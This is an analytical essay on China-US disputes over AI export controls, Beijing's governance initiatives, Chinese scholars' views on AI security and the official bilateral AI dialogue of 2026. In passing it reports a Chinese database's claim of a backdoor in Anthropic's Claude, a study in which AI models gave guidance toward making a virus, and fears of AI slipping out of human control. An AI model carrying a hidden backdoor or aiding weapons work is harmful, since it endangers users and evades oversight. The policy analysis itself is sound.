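Beijing has good grounds for saying that the rule reaches beyond American territory. BIS usually exempts foreign-made goods that contain only a small share of American content, but not in this case, so an American chip stays under US control after a foreign manufacturer has built it into a server. The rule also covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries in every country, because it applies according to where a customer or its parent has its headquarters. The ministries therefore have some basis for calling the rule "discriminatory," though the headquarters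 test covers all countries under a US arms embargo. It is harder to say whether such reach is illegitimate, and China claims a similar power over re-exports in its own export control law.

"Coercion" usually means using a threat to make someone act, so the word is a poor description of a refusal to sell chips to China and a better one of the position of data-centre operators in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster, operators that already provide significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The most direct pressure is on companies in places such as Malaysia and Brazil, and Beijing's complaint would be more persuasive if their governments made it too.

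The ministries gave no figures for damage to supply chains, and almost certainly had none, because they spoke two days before the rule took effect. The exemption for American buyers is a more concrete grievance. In Thailand, an American cloud company can import chips without the licence that a Thai competitor needs. BIS could argue that American companies are easier to supervise, but the exemption also gives them a commercial advantage.

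### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Beijing's alternative to these controls is the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, a gathering of countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme. The text, *Global AI Governance Initiative* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2023), is a set of non-binding principles. Those on access to technology closely match China's complaint against Washington. Under these principles, every country should have the same right to develop and use AI, regardless of its size, power or political system. China opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to obstruct others, and disrupting the AI supply chain through technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures".

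The Initiative doesn't name the United States or define a coercive measure. The word "unilateral" leaves room for restrictions that many countries agree on, such as UN sanctions. The word would not obviously exempt China's draft catalogue, which China also drew up alone, so Beijing has to argue that its own controls are not coercive.

The text's safety provisions call on developers to make their systems easier to explain and predict, and on governments to test AI according to its level of risk. They also say that AI should always remain "under human control". The text urges all countries, especially major powers, to be prudent about military AI, but does not propose a ban. It supports discussions at the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI, and calls for a larger voice for developing countries.

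The Chinese government also strongly defended sovereignty in the Initiative. Under the Initiative, companies that provide AI abroad should strictly obey local law, and nobody should use AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's social system. This protects Beijing's right to decide what chatbots may output in China. The same principle allows Washington to decide which software its civil servants use, so the protest of 21 October is difficult to reconcile with the Initiative.

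Xi announced the Initiative on the morning of 18 October in Beijing, hours after BIS released its second set of rules in Washington. It was probably not a reply to those rules, since officials would hardly have drafted a long text on privacy, ethics, testing and development overnight. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), the ministry's summary from that day, mentions exclusive groups but not American export rules or coercive measures. The controls of October 2022 are a more plausible target. The new rules did make the Initiative more topical, and within days China's ambassador to the UN asked the Secretary-General to circulate the text to the General Assembly, in *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (Zhang, 2023).

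China followed up in July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai by publishing a Global AI Governance Action Plan, which turned the principles into areas of work such as computing infrastructure, technical standards, open-source development and safety. Premier Li Qiang also proposed a world AI cooperation organization there. The commerce ministry presents the draft catalogue's easier terms for members as part of its support for poorer countries (Xinhua's Chinese report on the draft catalogue), and the terms may well help. But only members get them, so how well they fit with China's opposition to exclusive groups depends on how easily other countries can join.

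### Technology policy as a form of war

Some Chinese scholars go further than the ministries. Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University's Center for American Studies, and Wang Biye, a master's student there, argue that American technology policy now follows the logic of war. In *美国对华科技竞争“战争化”策略* (2025) ("Strategy of U.S. Tech-war Toward China"), they attribute this to a shift in power. China's economy grew from 40 to 64 per cent of the size of America's between 2010 and 2023. Its annual patent applications rose from 391,000 to 1.68 million, while America's rose from 490,000 to 598,000. A leading power that fears decline may start a preventive war while it is still ahead, and they see the US technology controls as a form of preventive war.

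They take their categories from Robert Pape and Thomas Schelling, American theorists of military coercion:

| Strategy | In war | In US technology policy, according to Cai and Wang |
|---|---|---|
| Attrition | Wear down the enemy's resources | Limits on investment, visas and scientific exchange |
| Punishment | Inflict pain until the enemy loses the will to fight | Closing markets to companies such as Huawei |
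| Denial | Weaken the enemy's ability to fight | Export controls on chips and other core technology |
| Risk | Create a danger of escalation until the enemy gives way | Technology alliances with Japan, South Korea, Australia and others |

Cai and Wang accept that US export controls were originally meant to preserve military superiority and prevent the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The US export control law of 2018 then tied national security to leadership in technology and manufacturing. Under that definition, a foreign company can become a security problem by being a strong competitor. Their example is a Huawei laptop with an Intel chip designed for AI. After it went on sale in 2024, Washington revoked licences that had allowed Intel and Qualcomm to supply Huawei.

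The comparison with war works less well elsewhere. An alliance to share technology is not much like a threat of uncontrolled escalation. Denial is a closer match, but in military theory it means weakening an opponent's capacity to fight, which is roughly what BIS says it is doing. Some of the article's evidence is also poor, such as its figure of 4.4 million for the net inflow of researchers to the United States in 2018, which is not credible. The article predicted tighter export controls under Trump. The easing of January 2026 counts against that prediction, but the rule of November 2026 supports it.

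Cai and Wang criticize the spread of security thinking in American technology policy, but they also advise China to raise its own awareness of technology security while staying open to cooperation. A state-funded project on digital sovereignty "from the perspective of the holistic view of national security" supported their work.

### The American reply

American defenders of the controls say the military danger is real. FDD, a Washington institute, argues in *Why Export Controls Work* (2025) that China wants advanced AI for its armed forces and that Washington should deny it the necessary chips. The institute offers little evidence that China wants AI for this purpose, but Chinese sources supply some. The State Council listed military uses of AI in its 2017 plan. Cai and Wang write that Chinese advances in electronic warfare and battlefield-management systems are challenging American superiority,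 and that China is gradually gaining the ability to counter joint operations by US forces. They write this to explain American anxiety, but it also makes the anxiety look reasonable.

This shows that the security reason is not only a pretext, but it doesn't justify every control. Washington would still have to show either that computing power rented by a commercial company is likely to reach the Chinese military or that the US government can't tell safe customers from dangerous ones.

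FDD also replies to the argument that the controls pushed China into building its own chip industry. It points out that Beijing set up a national semiconductor investment fund in 2014 and made self-sufficiency part of its Made in China 2025 programme in 2015, while American semiconductor controls only began to take shape after 2019. These dates are correct and fit the 2017 plan's remarks on chips.

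However, the ministries' complaint that the controls suppress Chinese companies could be true no matter when China began to seek self-reliance. FDD even helps their case by saying that the controls make Beijing's industrial plans "much harder" to carry out and that keeping them "preserves U.S. advantage". FDD does not speak for the US government, but a Chinese diplomat could quote it as evidence of containment.

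### The charge of double standards

Critics can reply that China's draft catalogue would also restrict exports of AI technology on national security grounds. The commerce ministry defends the restrictions by citing the danger of misuse, and its published answers to reporters add that China is following common international practice. The ministry also says its controls are "precise and limited" and leave the great majority of Chinese AI technologies free to export (Xinhua's Chinese report).

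The claim that the Chinese draft's controls are narrow is fairly well supported. The draft does not restrict remote use of Chinese models, whereas BIS has just restricted remote use of chips. The two governments control different things, but the Chinese draft is milder on remote access.

The appeal to common practice causes Beijing more trouble. If every major economy may restrict AI technology for security reasons, Washington may too, and the only dispute left is how far a government should go and whom it should target. American officials could defend their chip controls in almost the same words that analysts quoted by Global Times used to defend the draft. The analysts said that China used to depend on imported technology, now exports its own as well, and needs to stop core technologies from flowing out.

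Beijing's claim that it targets no country applies only to the catalogue. China has also banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and other critical minerals to the United States. It later suspended the ban, and China Money Network reported that the suspension was due to expire in late November 2026. In January 2026, China tightened controls on dual-use goods for Japan by name. Chinese officials can defend such measures as retaliation or as necessary for China's security, but they are then asking others to accept the kind of reason they call overstretched when Washington gives it. The ministries' statements of October and November 2026 offered no test for distinguishing valid security reasons from overstretched ones.

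## What Fu Ying, Tsinghua's security centre and other scholars argue

Scholars at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have gone further than the ministries in saying which AI dangers are real security matters. Their examples include terrorism, engineered diseases and accidents that another government mistakes for an attack. Because these dangers threaten both China and the United States, the scholars think the two countries have to deal with them together. They say much less about the US government's main worry, that American chips will strengthen the Chinese military.

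### Fu Ying's argument

Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister who founded CISS, was at first concerned with weapons. In 2020 she told a forum at Tsinghua that experts thought the weaponization of AI was inevitable and that the world needed "an appropriate governance path", according to Sarah Zheng in *China-US relations*. She proposed an inclusive international committee to agree on norms. By then she had led three rounds of unofficial talks with John Allen, a former commander of US forces in Afghanistan and then president of the Brookings Institution. They discussed which targets and data should be off limits to AI weapons, how international law applies to them, and how humans should oversee them.

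At a side event of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Fu Ying said that Chinese people worry about AI safety on two levels, according to CISS's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025). The first is the risk from applications already in use, which China handles through domestic regulation. The second is the risk from more advanced systems, which calls for international cooperation. She counts geopolitical interference as a third level of concern because hostility between the two leading AI powers blocks that cooperation. In *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, published after the summit, Fu (2025) recalled telling Henry Kissinger in 2019 that humanity could keep AI under control if China and the United States worked together, but that if they used AI against each other, "the machines are more likely to gain the upper hand".

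Fu blames "consistent US efforts to block China's technological progress" for damaging relations and so stopping the two sides from talking. This is plausible, but she doesn't show that restricting chips makes any AI system less safe. By presenting American technology policy as a danger to AI safety, she comes close to making a securitizing move herself, with humanity as the referent object, though she asks only for diplomacy. An American official could reply that if advanced AI is this dangerous, slowing down one of its main developers might reduce the danger. She doesn't address this reply in either text.

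In *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*, Fu compares AI with nuclear weapons. She writes that Washington and Moscow did build arms control and verification, though it took years. For AI weapons, she describes norms discussed in the work with Brookings, such as a ban on attacking nuclear power plants and large dams. She also reports the view of Kissinger and his co-authors that AI programs are much harder to inspect than physical weapons. That is a serious problem for her norms, and she offers no way to verify that states comply with them.

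Fu Ying demands far more of Washington than of Beijing. She criticizes the US government for impeding Chinese technology, for showing little interest in joint governance and for "Cold War mentality and zero-sum logic". She says Beijing should study foreign perspectives, explain its own and contribute solutions, but she suggests it already does all three and names no Chinese policy that should change.

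### The centre and its dialogue with Brookings

The talks that Fu and Allen began in October 2019 had reached fourteen rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). They are a Track II dialogue, a series of unofficial talks between experts and former officials. The two institutions have also published three reports on AI terminology. CISS runs a similar dialogue between China and Europe, and does research commissioned by China's ministries of foreign affairs, science and finance. This work gives its scholars access to government, but it is also a reason not to treat them as independent critics.

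Two American participants described the dialogue in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). David Edelman, a former US official, said it rested on mutual interest rather than trust. He said experts can explore where the two countries' policies might overlap, while governments keep "total deniability" about the results. Ryan Hass, who runs Brookings' China centre, said some meetings seemed to achieve nothing, and then progress came in sudden steps.

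### Which dangers count as security

CISS and Brookings discussed the misuse of AI by non-state actors in Munich in February 2026. A month later the centre published a collection of essays on the subject, *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (2026) ("The misuse of AI by non-state actors and its effects on international security"). The centre's deputy director, Xiao Qian, identifies four areas of danger: cyberattacks, disinformation, autonomous systems, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. She cites a study by the American research institute RAND in which three AI models from 2024 gave fairly accurate guidance on a step towards making a dangerous virus. She acknowledges that much of the evidence concerns possible misuse rather than recorded cases, though criminals already use AI in cyberattacks.

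Her CISS colleague Sun Chenghao writes about terrorists' use of AI. After the March 2024 attack on a Moscow concert hall, supporters of Islamic State's Khorasan branch circulated a video of an AI-generated newsreader announcing it. Sun still describes terrorist use of language models as scattered and experimental.

Xiao also objects to the shift from "AI safety" to "AI security". Several countries have founded AI safety institutes since 2024, she writes, but governments began to favour "security" in the year before her essay; Britain, for example, renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so she translates the second as *anquanhua*, "securitization", which criticises the change as well as describing it. She accepts that states may put national security first, but says they must define which AI risks belong to it,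 or the concept will expand and leave less room for cooperation.

Her essay suggests that a risk belongs on the shared security agenda if it crosses borders and no country can manage it alone. This test is useful for choosing what to negotiate about, but much less useful for judging American export controls. One state's fear of another's army isn't a shared risk, so it would fail the test even if it were well founded.

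Another essay in the collection shows how easily the category of threats can grow. Li Qiang, a specialist in military law at China University of Political Science and Law, defines non-state actors so broadly that they include companies, academic institutions and non-governmental organizations. He also writes that non-state actors can hardly be expected to use advanced AI responsibly. Taken literally, that judgement would cover Tencent and Alibaba, whose safety measures he later cites as good examples. He lists separatism and attempts to influence government decisions as threats to national security, alongside terrorist attacks.

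CISS has also become more cautious about open-source AI, or at least more specific. In Paris, Fu defended it, arguing that outsiders find flaws sooner, while the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio worried about misuse. A year later, Xiao wanted developers to decide capability by capability, allowing general reasoning to be open but restricting the release of models with proven abilities relevant to weapons of mass destruction.

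### Xiao Qian against the "race"

In a series of articles in 2026, Xiao argued that the idea of an AI race between China and the United States makes both less safe. *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* (Xiao, 2026) discusses the dispute over distillation. She wrote that American companies use similar methods among themselves, but that policymakers in Washington had turned a technical and legal question into one of national security. She warned against letting "security narratives" become "tools of exclusion". In May she added that talk of a race hides how interconnected AI development is and weakens the incentive to be careful, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) in the newsletter AI Safety in China.

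Her August 2026 CISS article, *Beyond the AI race*, is less convincing. Xiao contrasts a vision of AI as a strategic asset, guarded by export controls and alliances, with one of AI as a global public good, which she associates with China. But China has both visions, and the United States probably does too. The State Council's 2017 plan treated AI as a field of international competition, and a month before Xiao's article appeared, Chinese officials were discussing limits on foreign access to the country's best models.

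Xiao (2026) was more even-handed in September. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, she criticized Washington for seeking talks on shared risks while treating Chinese AI as a strategic threat. But she also wrote that Beijing "has yet to articulate publicly a clear agenda" for the talks, and had therefore let the Americans shape the agenda. She gave examples of suspicion on both sides. Washington had restricted imports of Chinese humanoid robots and power inverters. A Chinese vulnerability database had reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude.

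Xiao sorts the possible subjects of cooperation into three groups:

| Risk | What the two governments could do |
|---|---|
| Misuse by non-state actors | Agree on protected infrastructure and on a voluntary list of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities |
| Malfunction of advanced systems | Compare testing methods, report incidents, set up a joint technical working group |
| Effects on society | Discuss children's safety, jobs and education |

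She expects the clearest early gains from work on misuse, and the least political resistance on social effects.

Fu's best argument against the race is that a malfunction could be mistaken for an attack. If an AI system fails and disrupts another country's networks, that country's government may have little time to find out whether it is under attack, and the less it trusts the other side, the more likely it is to assume that it is. This argument holds whoever is to blame for the bad relations, and unlike Fu's appeals to responsibility, it gives Washington a selfish reason to talk to Beijing.

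### Disagreements among the scholars

Some Chinese academics are much harsher about American motives. Lu Chuanying, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, and Cai Yue, a doctoral student there, argue in *特朗普 2.0 时期中美人工智能博弈的新阶段* ("The new stage of China-US AI rivalry in the Trump 2.0 period", 2025) that Washington has changed its goal from staying ahead to making its lead permanent. They think the change came when Chinese models such as DeepSeek-R1 approached American performance with far less computing power. Washington no longer felt safe with a modest lead, so it extended its restrictions from chips to computing services, talent and allies' supply chains.

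This is a reasonable account of why controls might tighten as China catches up, but it explains less well why they sometimes loosen. In July 2025 Washington again allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chip to China, in return for about 15 per cent of the revenue. Lu and Cai read this as another way to raise China's costs and squeeze Huawei out of its home market. If both a ban and a sale count as proof of the same plan, it's hard to see what could count against it. Lu and Cai also make careless errors, such as attributing a February 2024 tightening of "Buy American" rules to Trump, who was not in office.

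Even so, Lu and Cai favour cooperation on risk research and crisis management. Lu's chapter in the CISS report of June 2026 is also much calmer. He says that American policy concentrates on the most capable models, while China treats AI as infrastructure to spread through the whole economy, and he considers both choices rational. The difference in tone may come partly from the subject, but it is a reason not to judge Chinese opinion only by CISS's English publications.

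In the same report, Qi Haotian of Peking University sorts military AI by level of risk. On the battlefield, where AI speeds up targeting and logistics, he expects intense competition but fairly limited danger. When commanders use AI to direct whole operations, a local incident could escalate faster than people can control it. He sees the greatest danger at the nuclear level. If AI helps one side find a weaker opponent's nuclear forces, the opponent may fear losing them and feel pressure to use them first.

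Qi goes further than Fu and admits that each country regards the other as its main competitor in military AI and that neither will give up an advantage voluntarily. He sees this as more than a security dilemma, because both want to use AI to change the balance in their own favour. In his view, recognizing a common danger won't be enough to stop them. This is a problem for Fu's argument, which relies heavily on such recognition.

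The scholars also disagree about how useful nuclear precedents are for governing AI. Sun wants to extend the existing Chinese-American agreement on human control of nuclear weapons to Britain, France and Russia. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, and would instead examine each step of a nuclear decision and agree where AI must not be used. Zheng Lefeng, a doctoral researcher at CISS, warns in the March collection that states can't simply copy nuclear non-proliferation for AI. They could control nuclear material because it was scarce and hard to produce, whereas AI is commercial, easy to copy and spread across the civilian economy. He would therefore focus controls on its most dangerous uses.

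### The official talks

The Chinese and US governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Xi and Biden agreed that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. AI Safety in China credits the Geneva meeting for this agreement, but the link looks weak. Zheng Lefeng says that the talks stalled without substantive progress, partly because the US administration changed, and that the nuclear agreement was largely symbolic. Hass called the Geneva meeting "shambolic" because the two sides had arrived with different expectations.

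Official talks on AI then lapsed for two years. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it could begin within four to eight weeks, but it took about four months. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that the two sides had held a first AI dialogue during trade talks in the United States. The state broadcaster CCTV reported that Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led it.

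Trump and Xi also agreed that month on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on another round of talks in November, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026). The agenda was mostly about security, although trade officials were now handling AI alongside tariffs, which looks like desecuritization. Bessent wanted to prevent misunderstandings, compare ways of testing models before release and keep humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Straits Times reported that Trump had said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

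The incident channel is still vague. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements leave out who would staff it and what would happen after an alert. Qi's proposal in June was more specific. Officials would use such a channel only to establish whether a dangerous anomaly was real, faked or spreading, and would leave blame for later. A standard message would give the time, the sector affected, the likely source and the steps taken to contain it.

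It is unclear whether the November round took place. Bessent had expected Trump and Xi to advance the dialogue in Shenzhen. But on 24 November, after that meeting, Gilad Abiri's Caixin commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the China-US AI dialogue discuss next?") still had a caption describing the round as set for November.

### Dialogue and export controls

A sceptic in Washington could suspect that Beijing wants these talks mainly to loosen export controls, and there is some support for this. Fu treats American restrictions as an obstacle to AI safety, and Xiao suggests that governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. Cai Cuihong, the Fudan scholar who compares US technology policy to war, set her own conditions in May 2026. She wrote that China would not accept risk assessments "defined unilaterally by the US", and that AI security should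 not become a reason to securitize civilian AI, cloud services or scientific exchange.

China was evidently not making all contact conditional on relief from export controls, however, because Xi still met Trump after Washington restricted remote access to chips two days before Trump arrived in Shenzhen. Xiao, too, asks only for restraint shortly before meetings. Her advice also applies to Beijing, which published its draft export catalogue between the September talks and the planned November round, though Washington ignored it more plainly.

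Sun's essay in the March collection is even harder to reconcile with the suspicion. He wants multilateral export controls on highly capable models and key equipment, and wants cloud companies to check who is training large models on their computers. He thinks existing controls mostly serve technological competition, but grants that they also help keep powerful models away from unidentified users. He worries about terrorists rather than Chinese companies, but he sees the same gap in controls on rented computing power that BIS moved to close in November. Qi disagrees and prefers stronger institutions and safeguards to broad limits on the spread of AI.

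### Has Track II made a difference?

Qi writes that the unofficial dialogues have had "tangible policy impact", but gives no example. The timing offers some circumstantial evidence. Three months after CISS and Brookings discussed non-state actors in Munich, Bessent said the planned official talks were meant to keep powerful models from such actors. In May, Xiao called for a way to communicate about AI incidents, and on 3 September proposed emergency contact points. The two presidents agreed on their channel that same month.

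Both governments could have reached these ideas without CISS. Cai Cuihong also proposed incident reporting in May, and the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a large Beijing think tank, was citing Anthropic's Mythos model as a sign of how quickly the risks were growing. Hotlines have been a familiar idea since Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963. Qi himself says the next step is to break through "bureaucratic barriers" and bring the results of these dialogues into military decisions, which suggests that most of the results have not yet reached those decisions.
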